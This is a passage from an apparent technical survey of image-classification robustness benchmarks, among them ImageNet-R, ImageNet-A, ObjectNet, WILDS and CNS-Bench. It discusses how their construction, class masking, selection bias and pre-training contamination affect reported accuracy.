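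ImageNet-R also contains drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two sets aren't independent, and an average over both, like that of Singh and colleagues, counts some drawings twice. Both sets are much less useful as tests of distribution shift for models whose pre-training data already contain many drawings, so researchers have made cleaned versions of rendition sets.

### Scoring on 200 of 1,000 classes

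Most ImageNet classifiers output a score for each of 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-R only has images from 200 of them. A tester can keep the other 800 classes or delete them before picking the highest score, which is called masking. Suppose the image is a cartoon of a hen and the two highest scores are 9.1 for "comic book" and 8.4 for "hen". If the tester keeps all the classes, the answer is "comic book" and counts as wrong. If the tester uses masking and "comic book" is one of the deleted classes, the answer is "hen" and counts as right.

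Masking means dropping 800 rows of $W$ for a linear head, or leaving out 800 of the sentences for zero-shot CLIP. It cannot lower a given classifier's accuracy on a given set of images, because a class that scores highest among 1,000 also scores highest among any 200 that include it. Masking also raises the accuracy of random guessing from 0.1% to 0.5%.

The choice of classes greatly affects the reported drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 has a top-1 accuracy of about 76% on all of ImageNet, but 92.1% on ordinary photographs from ImageNet-R's 200 classes, because there are fewer wrong answers to choose from and the set was designed to avoid classes that look alike. Its accuracy on the renditions is 36.1%. Comparing this with the 76% gives a drop of 40 points, but the drop on the same classes is 56 points. A paper that reports a drop on a 200-class set should therefore state which photographs it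 used as the reference and whether it masked the scores for the other 800 classes.

In a few-shot experiment, a researcher can either mask a head trained on 1,000 classes or train a new head on the 200 classes alone. The new head is trained without labelled images from the other 800 classes, so the two classifiers' predictions may differ.

### ImageNet-A: photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a standard classifier fails on them. They cover 200 classes, though not the same 200 as ImageNet-R. The photographs come from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label their own pictures.

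Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks, one with a head fine-tuned for the 200 classes and the other with a masked 1,000-class head. They ran both networks on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited each kind of confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 cases, and picked clear photographs by hand. Of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs they downloaded, 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 were chosen by hand.

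Many of the failures come from the objects' surroundings. Networks tend to label a picture of a feeder "hummingbird" or a picture of snow "shovel". For frames of one swimming alligator, the predictions included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

This kind of filter also collects labelling mistakes. If a user has labelled a damselfly as a dragonfly, a network that correctly doesn't classify it as a dragonfly appears to fail, and the filter keeps the photograph. If 1% of the 81,413 downloads had a wrong label and nearly all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 9% of the 8,925 photographs that remained. The safeguard is a final check by hand, for which graduate students memorised the class list and rejected photographs that showed objects from more than one class. The makers estimate that human accuracy on the finished set is about 90%, so wrong labels can't explain most of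 the failures.

The dependence on ResNet-50 is harder to answer. For any other classifier $B$, the set measures something close to

$$P(B \text{ is right} \mid \text{ResNet-50 is wrong})$$

and this depends on how similar $B$'s mistakes are to ResNet-50's. Suppose classifiers A and B are each right on 900 of 1,000 photographs, and that 60 photographs defeat both. A test set made of A's 100 mistakes gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 40%. A test set made of B's mistakes gives the opposite result. Neither classifier is better than the other, but each test set shows a clear winner.

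Hendrycks and colleagues reply that networks that had no part in the filtering also misclassify most of the photographs. A DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, scores around 2%, and a vision transformer, DeiT-base, scores only 28.2%, whereas a typical classifier scores at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The weaknesses are therefore widely shared. But the set is a doubtful basis for comparing designs, because a newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.2%, and some of the gap between it and the transformer may be due to the filter.

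In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-A to test CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist tiny malicious pixel changes. The models averaged 34.2% accuracy, lower than ordinary CLIP, so the fine-tuning had made them worse at recognising difficult, unaltered photographs.

### ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions

Ordinary photographs usually show a chair upright in a room, from head height. ObjectNet deliberately includes less typical views. Crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions on how to rotate each object, what to put it in front of and where to hold the camera. The dataset has about 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. Only these 113 are useful for testing an ImageNet classifier, and they are all household objects, so the wildlife team can't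 use ObjectNet to measure performance on animals.

The makers controlled background, rotation and viewpoint, but not the rest of the scene. Ali Borji objected that the photographs are uncropped, so the classifier has to name one object in a scene that may contain several. If the intended object is an oven glove lying next to a kettle, the test counts "kettle" as wrong even though there is a kettle in the picture. When Borji cropped the photographs to the intended object, accuracy rose considerably but remained far below accuracy on ImageNet. This result supports the makers' main conclusion, but not the full size of the drop they had reported.

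### ImageNet-C: damage to the pixels

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each kind comes in five strengths, so every image has 75 altered copies. Each copy keeps the object, background and label of the original, so any drop in accuracy is due to the damage. The cause of a drop is harder to isolate in every test set of real photographs.

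Dünkel and colleagues found that models rank differently depending on how strong the corruption is, at least for loss of contrast, which they tested at seven levels. Averaging over all the levels hides this, since a classifier with a better average than another can still do worse in light fog.

Artificial corruptions may not resemble natural ones. To test this for blur, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurred photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on these photographs. The comparison covers only blur, and robustness to corruptions rarely carries over to other natural shifts. A newer test set, LAION-C, uses corruptions designed for models pre-trained on web images.

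### Sets made with image generators

Image generators can make more realistic changes than ImageNet-C while keeping some of its control. Dünkel and colleagues' CNS-Bench covers 14 shifts. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and sculpture, and six are kinds of weather or dust. It has 192,168 images in 100 ImageNet classes, at six strengths from 0 (no shift) to 2.5.

For each combination of class and shift, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for the generator Stable Diffusion, 1,400 sets in all. The generator's weights become

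$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}$$

where $\theta$ are the original weights, $\theta_{\text{shift}}$ are the extra ones and $s$ is the strength. A picture of a bison can thus go from clear weather to heavy snow in steps. The generator produces an image gradually out of noise, and the extra weights act only during the last 75% of the steps, so the animal and its position stay roughly the same.

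A strong shift can destroy the object in an image, so an automatic filter makes four checks on each image and removes it if two fail. The checks compare the image with a text description and with its unshifted version. In a user study, only about 1% of the remaining images didn't show the right class. But most of the checks rely on CLIP, so the filter is more likely to remove images that CLIP recognises poorly, which could inflate CLIP's results. Dünkel and colleagues did keep ImageNet-trained models out of the filter, and a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped about as much on the filtered images as on images that people had sorted by hand.

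The accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet fell from 87% with no shift to 69% at the highest strength, while that of zero-shot CLIP with the same architecture fell only from 87% to 81%. For painting styles, the ranking of architectures changed with strength, and the ordinary vision transformer was among the best at low strength but worse than its rivals at high strength. On cartoons, models tended to fail suddenly at a strength of 1.5, perhaps because they began to predict "comic book". That class isn't among the 100 in CNS-Bench, but the benchmark counts predictions over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Masking the other 900 would remove this error.

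Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, use a generator to look for failures. The name refers to changes that are neither tiny nor extreme. Their program works as follows:

1. It starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and a language model proposes ten edits. An edit can add another object, alter the dragonfly's appearance or change the setting.
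2. A second language model measures each caption's perplexity, and the program discards captions at or above 80. A perplexity of 80 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely ones.
3. An image generator draws the captions that are left, and an object detector throws out pictures in which it can't find the dragonfly.
4. A ResNet-50 classifies the rest. The caption whose picture gives it the largest error becomes the starting point for another round.

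Sivakumar and colleagues made 178,170 images from 9,950 ImageNet photographs over three rounds, and they call the number of rounds the depth. Four classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy at depth 1, 49.5% at depth 2 and 24.0% at depth 3. On ImageNet-A's classes, a broader group of models averaged 22.62% at depth 3, compared with 27.13% on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-D is an earlier generated set whose makers also selected images that models fail on and had people check them. The models averaged 19.69% on ImageNet-D and 11.77% on the new images of the same classes.

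The artificial look of the pictures isn't the cause, since generated images with plain captions and no edits lower the models' accuracy by at most one point. Caution is still warranted because perplexity measures whether a sentence is fluent, and a fluent sentence can describe an absurd scene. One of the paper's examples is a dragonfly perched on a teacup with small planets orbiting it.

The detector also makes mistakes. People who checked 699 generated images disagreed with it on 178. It had passed 79 images that didn't contain the object and rejected 99 that did. The paper reports a success rate of 84%, which the main text calls recall and the supplement calls precision. Either way, between 13% and 16% of the images that pass the detector lack the object. The last step probably raises this share, because an image without a dragonfly will give a dragonfly classifier a large error.

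The edit that most often produced the hardest image added a hot-air balloon, and "balloon" is itself an ImageNet class. A classifier that answers "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon makes the kind of mistake Borji criticized in ObjectNet. For ImageNet-A, such pictures were rejected by hand.

### Shift or difficulty?

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-D and the Goldilocks set all contain images chosen because a model failed on them. Low accuracy on such a set could mean that the images come from an unfamiliar source, or only that they are the hardest ones from a familiar source. The three versions of ImageNet-V2 show that selection alone can change accuracy by 14 points.

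Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of difficulty, meant as an illustration. Each classifier has a skill $s$, and each image has a difficulty. Within one test set, the difficulties form a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on $\mu$, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take $\sigma = 1$ and raise $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with a skill of 1.5 falls from 86% to 76%, and one with a skill of 2.5 falls from 96% to 92%. Every classifier loses accuracy, the weaker one loses more, and the order stays the same. Many studies of distribution shift report just this pattern, so the pattern can't show that a shift has taken place.

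Training on some of the new images is more informative, because if they come from a new source with its own regularities, a classifier should be able to learn those regularities. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 images per class, and its accuracy on the rest stayed below 2%. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and their generated images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by two points. The comparison is a little unfair, since ImageNet-A was filtered against the same network that was then fine-tuned on it, and the rendition experiment used many more images. Still, ImageNet-R looks like a shift that a model can partly learn, while ImageNet-A looks more like a collection of unrelated hard cases.

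Hendrycks and colleagues counter this argument with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets' feature vectors. The distance was about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them, so ImageNet-A's images do differ statistically from ImageNet's. But picking only the hard images from one source would also change their average features, as would a different mix of classes, so the distance doesn't settle where the difficulty comes from.

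There is some evidence that the edits in the Goldilocks images affect accuracy apart from the selection. Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the search with six different classifiers selecting the images, then examined those that all six had picked as hardest. For the five most commonly picked edits, three zero-shot models that had no part in the selection scored 2 to 12 points lower on these images than on other edits of the same photographs. That is much less than the 53 points lost between depth 1 and depth 3, although selection happens again in each round. Testing on randomly chosen edited images would separate the two effects more clearly.

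Images selected using a model are best treated as a test of difficulty, and they are useful for finding what kinds of mistakes a classifier makes. They are a poor guide to how much accuracy the wildlife team would lose at a new camera, because the pictures there will include easy ones. A few-shot classifier built on a ResNet-50 encoder would also be at a disadvantage on ImageNet-A.

| Set | Images | ImageNet classes | What changes | Main weakness |
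|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Nothing, by intention | Selection let in more doubtful photographs |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Colour and texture | Duplicates; classes too alike to draw |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Style | Shape and perspective change too |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Difficulty, surroundings | Depends on ResNet-50's mistakes |
| ObjectNet | About 50,000 | 113 (of its 313) | Background, rotation, viewpoint | Other objects in the picture |
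| ImageNet-C | 75 versions of 50,000 | 1,000 | Pixels | Artificial damage |
| ImageNet-D | 4,835 | 113 | Generated background, texture, material | Chosen because models fail |
| CNS-Bench | 192,168 | 100 | Style or weather, in graded strengths | Filter relies largely on CLIP |
| Goldilocks (ImageNet part) | 178,170 | Up to 1,000 | Added objects, appearance, setting | Missing or competing objects |

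## Test sets from hospitals, camera traps and other field sources

Most of the ImageNet-based sets needed new images, and how those images were chosen often affected the results. An easier way to create a shift is to divide an existing collection by metadata such as each image's camera, hospital, year or region. For example, a researcher can train a classifier on images from some cameras and test it on images from the rest. Nobody picks the test images one by one, so the selection bias of ImageNet-V2 can't arise in the same way.

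WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, is the usual model for this approach. It has ten datasets, six of them made of images, and each example has a domain $d$ as well as a label. In the wildlife set, each camera is a domain. If $P_d$ is the distribution of labelled images from domain $d$, the training and test sources are two mixtures:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

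Each weight $q_d$ is the share of domain $d$ in the mixture. In domain generalisation, the training and test mixtures have no domains in common, so the classifier is tested only at sites absent from training. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training but in a different proportion, and the score is usually the accuracy on the domain where the classifier is least accurate.

### iWildCam: new cameras

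The wildlife set in WILDS, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 of the Wildlife Conservation Society's camera traps. Koh and colleagues adapted it from *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020), which was also designed to study how well classifiers handle new locations. They randomly assigned each camera to training, validation or testing, then set aside photographs taken on some days by the training cameras for the in-distribution (ID) tests.

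| Part | Photographs | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 | 243 |
| ID validation | 7,314 | Training cameras, other days |
| ID test | 8,154 | Training cameras, other days |
| OOD validation | 14,961 | 32 new ones |
| OOD test | 42,791 | 48 new ones |

A camera trap takes pictures in short bursts, and the frames of one burst look nearly the same. Koh and colleagues kept each burst within one part of the data. Otherwise, the in-distribution test set would contain near-copies of training photographs.

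The classes are very unbalanced. The ten most common of the 182 classes, led by "empty", ocellated turkey and great curassow, make up about 69% of the photographs. The rare classes include endangered species, which ecologists most need to count correctly. Koh and colleagues therefore use macro F1 as their main score. For each class, precision is the share of photographs the classifier assigns to it that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's photographs that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the average of F1 over classes.

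Singh and colleagues instead use average per-class accuracy, which is recall averaged over the classes and doesn't account for precision. Suppose ten test photographs show a margay, and a classifier finds all ten but also labels 30 other photographs "margay". Its accuracy on margays is 100%, but its precision is 25% and its F1 is 40%. Average per-class accuracy and F1 results therefore aren't comparable.

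Cameras differ in their light, vegetation and viewing angle, and in which animals regularly pass them. If agoutis keep passing the same fallen log, a classifier can learn to recognise the log instead of the agouti. Koh and colleagues suspect that this is why classifiers lose accuracy at new cameras. Some labels are also wrong, because some ecologists give every frame of a burst the same label, and a picture of bare ground may be labelled as an ocelot if the ocelot has just left. These errors limit the accuracy any classifier can reach at both old and new cameras.

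Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on all the training photographs. Its macro F1 was 47.0 at the old cameras and 31.0 at the new test cameras. Its top-1 accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Rare species probably account for most of the difference between the two drops, though macro F1 also depends on which species appear in each set of photographs.

### Camelyon17: a new hospital

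Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, taken from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each about a tenth of a millimetre wide. A patch is labelled "tumour" if a pathologist marked tumour anywhere in its central 32-by-32-pixel square, and "normal" otherwise.

Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies 34,904 for OOD validation, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the OOD test. Each part has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so there is no label shift and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The hospitals differ mainly in the colours of their stains, the dyes that laboratories use to make tissue structures visible. Their scanners and patients can differ too.

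Koh and colleagues trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, from scratch ten times. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth hospital, where the standard deviation across the ten runs was 6.4 points. The ID accuracy may be too high because some ID patches may overlap with training patches. Both sets come from the same 30 slides, and neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area.

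The fifth hospital's patches could simply be harder. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. A network can therefore learn to classify these patches once it has seen a few from the same source, which points to a real distribution shift. (Researchers have also reported conflicting evidence on whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy on this set.)

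### Satellite images, drawings and new subtypes

Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, trained classifiers on 4 to 16 images per class and tested them on four more sets of this kind and on ImageNet. Their results for zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder help show what each set measures.

**fMoW** (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use. In WILDS, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The average accuracy of a fine-tuned DenseNet-121 fell from 59.7% to 53.0%. In Africa it fell from 69.1% to 32.3%, while no other region lost more than 11 points. When Koh and colleagues replaced half the training images with ones from 2013 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%. The African images also have a higher proportion of single homes and a lower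 proportion of recreational facilities than images from elsewhere, so part of the loss may be due to label shift.

Wang and colleagues split fMoW by region instead of by year, with the Americas as ID and Africa and Europe as OOD, and use only 60 classes. "OOD accuracy on fMoW" can therefore refer to a shift between regions or between years. Zero-shot CLIP scored 18.4% on the Americas and averaged 17.2% on Africa and Europe.

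**DomainNet** has about 0.6 million images in 345 classes and six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs, sketches and quick doodles. Peng, Huang and colleagues (*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, 2018) collected five of the styles by searching image search engines for phrases such as "aeroplane painting". Twenty people spent about 2,500 hours removing wrong results, and kept an image only if two of them accepted it. The doodles come from players of the online game "Quick, Draw!".

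For their few-shot tests, Wang and colleagues train on the sketches and treat the other five styles as OOD. The OOD images therefore include ordinary photographs, the style most familiar to CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP scored 62.8% on the sketches, 83.2% on the photographs and 13.8% on the doodles. Its OOD average of 55.8% is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one style.

**Living17 and Entity30** test whether a classifier recognises new subtypes of a known class, such as Dalmatians after training on poodles and terriers. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built both from ImageNet by merging its classes into broader ones. Living17 has 17 broad classes with four ImageNet classes in each, and Entity30 has 30 with eight in each. Half of each group, chosen at random, goes into training and the other half into testing. (They call this subpopulation shift too, although here the test subtypes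 are absent from training.)

They started from WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy that ImageNet uses for its class names, but had to rearrange it because it groups words by meaning. For example, WordNet puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings" although they look nothing alike.

To check that the task was fair, Santurkar and colleagues showed people two unnamed groups of training images and asked them to sort new images into the groups. On Living17 and Entity30, people did about as well with new subtypes as with familiar ones, while standard networks usually lost more than 30% of their accuracy. The two losses aren't directly comparable, because people chose between two groups while the networks chose among 17 or 30.

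Zero-shot CLIP loses no accuracy on the test subtypes of either set. It scored 89.8% on Living17's training subtypes and 93.7% on its test subtypes, and about 70% on both halves of Entity30. CLIP learned from web captions, so the split between training and test subtypes doesn't correspond to a split in its own training data. An encoder trained on all of ImageNet has also already seen the test subtypes.

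### Several shifts at once

A new camera trap can change both the background and the mix of animals at the same time. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies such combinations, using the three kinds of shift that Wiles and colleagues defined: spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift.

Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, training over 100,000 models. Five datasets that record several attributes of each image, including dSprites and the face collection CelebA, supply 165 of the pairs, and iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17 supply one each. In each of the five, one attribute is the label and three others can shift. Applying each of three kinds of shift to each of these attributes gives nine cases per dataset. Two or all three kinds can also be combined, in four ways,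 and each combination can be assigned to the attributes in six ways, which gives another 24 cases. In dSprites, for example, shape can correlate with object colour while one background colour never appears in training.

Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones. Spurious correlation was the exception, because it lowered accuracy so much on its own that adding another shift hardly lowered it further. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others.

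The 26 methods included seven large pre-trained models used zero-shot. These averaged 82.3% on the five controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the three real-world ones. A small ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on each training set, averaged 81.5% on the controlled datasets and 61.6% on the real-world ones.

| Zero-shot model | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 14.0% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
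| CLIP, large size | 13.7% | 23.5% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6% | 16.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 25.6% | 58.1% |

The fine-tuned ResNet-18 had a large advantage because it learned from labelled images of each task, while the zero-shot models had none. The controlled tasks also have only two to five classes, so high scores are easier to reach there than on iWildCam or fMoW. But the number of classes can't explain the low scores on Camelyon17, where guessing gives 50% and the best of the seven models reached 68%. That figure is also somewhat inflated, since Jeon and colleagues tried several prompts for most of the models and reported the best result. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

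### Why web pre-training helps less here

One reason is that images like these are scarce on the web. Wang and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images, for the names of the classes in their test sets. They kept up to 500 images per class for most of the sets but only ten per class for fMoW, because the search returned so few satellite images. LAION-400M is only a stand-in for the web images CLIP was trained on.

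A familiar animal looks different in a camera-trap image. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) contrasts centred, focused pictures from the nature site iNaturalist with camera-trap frames of the same species. People usually share their better photographs, while a camera trap takes a picture whenever it is triggered, even if no animal is in the frame.

Class names can also be a poor guide to the labels. "Ocelot" describes its class well, but in Camelyon17 a patch with tumour only near its edge isn't labelled "tumour", a rule that wouldn't appear in an ordinary caption. A model can learn this rule from labelled images, but Singh and colleagues found that, when labels were limited, some encoders pre-trained on ImageNet beat the web-trained CLIP on both iWildCam and Camelyon17.

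GPT-4o scored 51.8% zero-shot on iWildCam, far above CLIP, so a general-purpose model can recognise many of the animals.

### Few held-out sites

Camelyon17 has 85,054 OOD test patches, enough to make the usual 95% margin for a single trained network only about 0.3 points either way. That margin treats the patches as independent and describes accuracy at one hospital. For the question of how a classifier does at new hospitals in general, the test set is a sample of one, and Koh and colleagues chose that hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Their results at the two groups of held-out sites show how much the choice matters:

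| Score | Training sites | OOD validation sites | OOD test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam, top-1 accuracy | 75.7% | 62.7% | 71.6% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

Accuracy on the two held-out hospitals differs by almost 15 points, partly because Koh and colleagues used the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training, which favours that hospital. On iWildCam, top-1 accuracy is lower on the validation cameras but macro F1 is lower on the test cameras, partly because the validation cameras took fewer empty pictures.

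Singh and colleagues report their OOD results on the validation sites, because those sets are smaller and take less compute to test on. In Camelyon17, the validation hospital is easier than the test hospital, so their scores aren't comparable with results on the official test set.

The choice of hospital can also change which method looks better. CORAL, a training method that pushes the feature vectors from different hospitals towards the same average and spread, scored 86.2% at the fourth hospital, slightly above standard training. At the fifth, it scored 59.5%, almost 11 points below standard training.

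Holding out each Camelyon17 hospital in turn would give five results instead of one, though all the hospitals would still be Dutch. Koh and colleagues do something similar in PovertyMap, a WILDS set for estimating wealth from satellite images, where they repeat the test with five different groups of held-out countries.

WILDS makes performance drops at new sites look more common than they are, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop. They left out several others, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different places, because the shift made little difference to performance.

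## How pre-training data changes what a test measures

CLIP does poorly on camera-trap and tissue images but looks very robust on some of the ImageNet-based sets. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares zero-shot CLIP with a network of the same design (ViT-B/16) trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP |
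|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| ObjectNet | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 50.9% | 77.8% |

CLIP is 17 points worse on ordinary photographs and 27 points better on ImageNet-R's paintings, cartoons and toys. Wang and colleagues suspect that overlap between CLIP's pre-training data and the test sets explains part of its robustness. The suspicion rests on a short argument:

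1. A test set is OOD for a model only if its kind of image was absent from the model's training data.
2. Web-scale pre-training data include sketches, paintings and blurred photographs.
3. So a web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-C need not show that it can generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image.

The first premise is a definition relative to the pre-training data, but its word "absent" is too strict because ImageNet's training set contains a few drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) puts their share at 0.4% to 1.2%. In its experiments, ResNet-50s trained on about a million ImageNet images that were more clearly photographs did about as well on drawings as networks trained on ordinary ImageNet samples. A trace of a style seems to make little difference, so "rare" would be a better word.

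To check the second premise, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated how many renditions LAION-400M contains. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 million web pictures. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. A photograph with a watermark therefore still counted as natural, while a picture with flat or simplified surfaces counted as a rendition. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole deduplicated collection. At a strict confidence threshold, the classifiers labelled 7.9% of the pictures, or about 16 million, as renditions. With ordinary thresholds the share was 13.9%.

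Corrupted photographs are also common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION images that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. LAION is only a stand-in for CLIP's training images, but those very likely include some sketches.

Even if both premises hold, CLIP might have classified drawings well without training on any. Testing this requires retraining it on data that contains no drawings.

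### Ruling out captions, prompts and size

CLIP differs from an ImageNet-trained network in several ways besides its training images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, where they come from, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive training method, which compares matching and mismatched pairs of images and text. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy above the level expected from its ID accuracy.

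To isolate the effect of captions, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. It then compared models trained on these photographs with the captions, as CLIP is, to models trained on them with the ordinary class labels. The two groups of models were about equally robust on most of the shifted test sets, and neither was close to as robust as the original CLIP.

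Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a web-like source of pictures and dropping nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. They pre-trained an encoder on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The encoder reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and their captions.

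More than a hundred variations of the prompts gave no real gain in robustness, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet pictures. Dataset size doesn't explain the robustness either, because earlier studies found that training on a random part of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness about the same.

The remaining explanation for the robustness is the source of the training images. Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of that source, but their experiments compare whole collections and don't vary diversity on its own. A model trained on a collection like YFCC might learn features that carry over to drawings, or the collection might simply contain drawings.

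### Copies of test images, and other images in the same style

Pre-training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. In sample contamination, the data contain the test images or near-copies of them. In domain contamination, the data contain other images of the same kind. If ImageNet-Sketch has a pencil drawing of a violin, a second upload of that drawing in the pre-training data is sample contamination, and a pencil drawing of a chair by someone else is domain contamination.

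The 2023 study *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* dealt with the first kind. In its broadest experiment, it removed the roughly 12 million pictures most similar to six ImageNet test sets and trained a CLIP model on the remaining 187 million. The model still generalised well, so near-copies can't be the main reason for CLIP's success. But the filter removed only pictures that closely matched a test image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2023 study, later ran their style classifiers on the 187 million pictures and found that at least 6.4%, or 11 to 12 million, were still clear renditions such as drawings and paintings.

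In their own experiment, they removed the whole style from the training data. Of the 200 million pictures, about 57 million were classified as natural with high confidence and became LAION-Natural, and about 16 million were classified as renditions with high confidence and became LAION-Rendition. They left out the 64% that fell in between at these strict settings. They then trained CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 encoder from scratch on LAION-Natural, on a random sample of the same size, and on mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the photographs.

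The test sets needed cleaning too. Of 1,000 hand-checked ImageNet-R images, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. Of 1,000 DomainNet "paintings", 101 were natural images. Filtering with the same classifiers cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847, still in 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564, in 991 classes. Most of the images removed from ImageNet-R must have been real renditions that the classifier couldn't identify confidently, so the cleaned set has a larger share of obvious ones.

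| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Cleaned natural sets | Cleaned rendition sets |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half and accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions in the original test sets, four points more than in the cleaned test sets, presumably because some of the original "renditions" were photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger collections, which they couldn't test.

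The filter may have changed more than the style of the pictures. It didn't control which objects appear in each collection, and it removed ambiguous pictures, some of which mix photograph and drawing. Models trained on the mixtures still do as well on renditions as those trained on the random sample, even though the mixtures also exclude ambiguous pictures, which partly addresses this concern. But some objects may still appear on the web mainly as drawings, so a model trained only on photographs would rarely see them.

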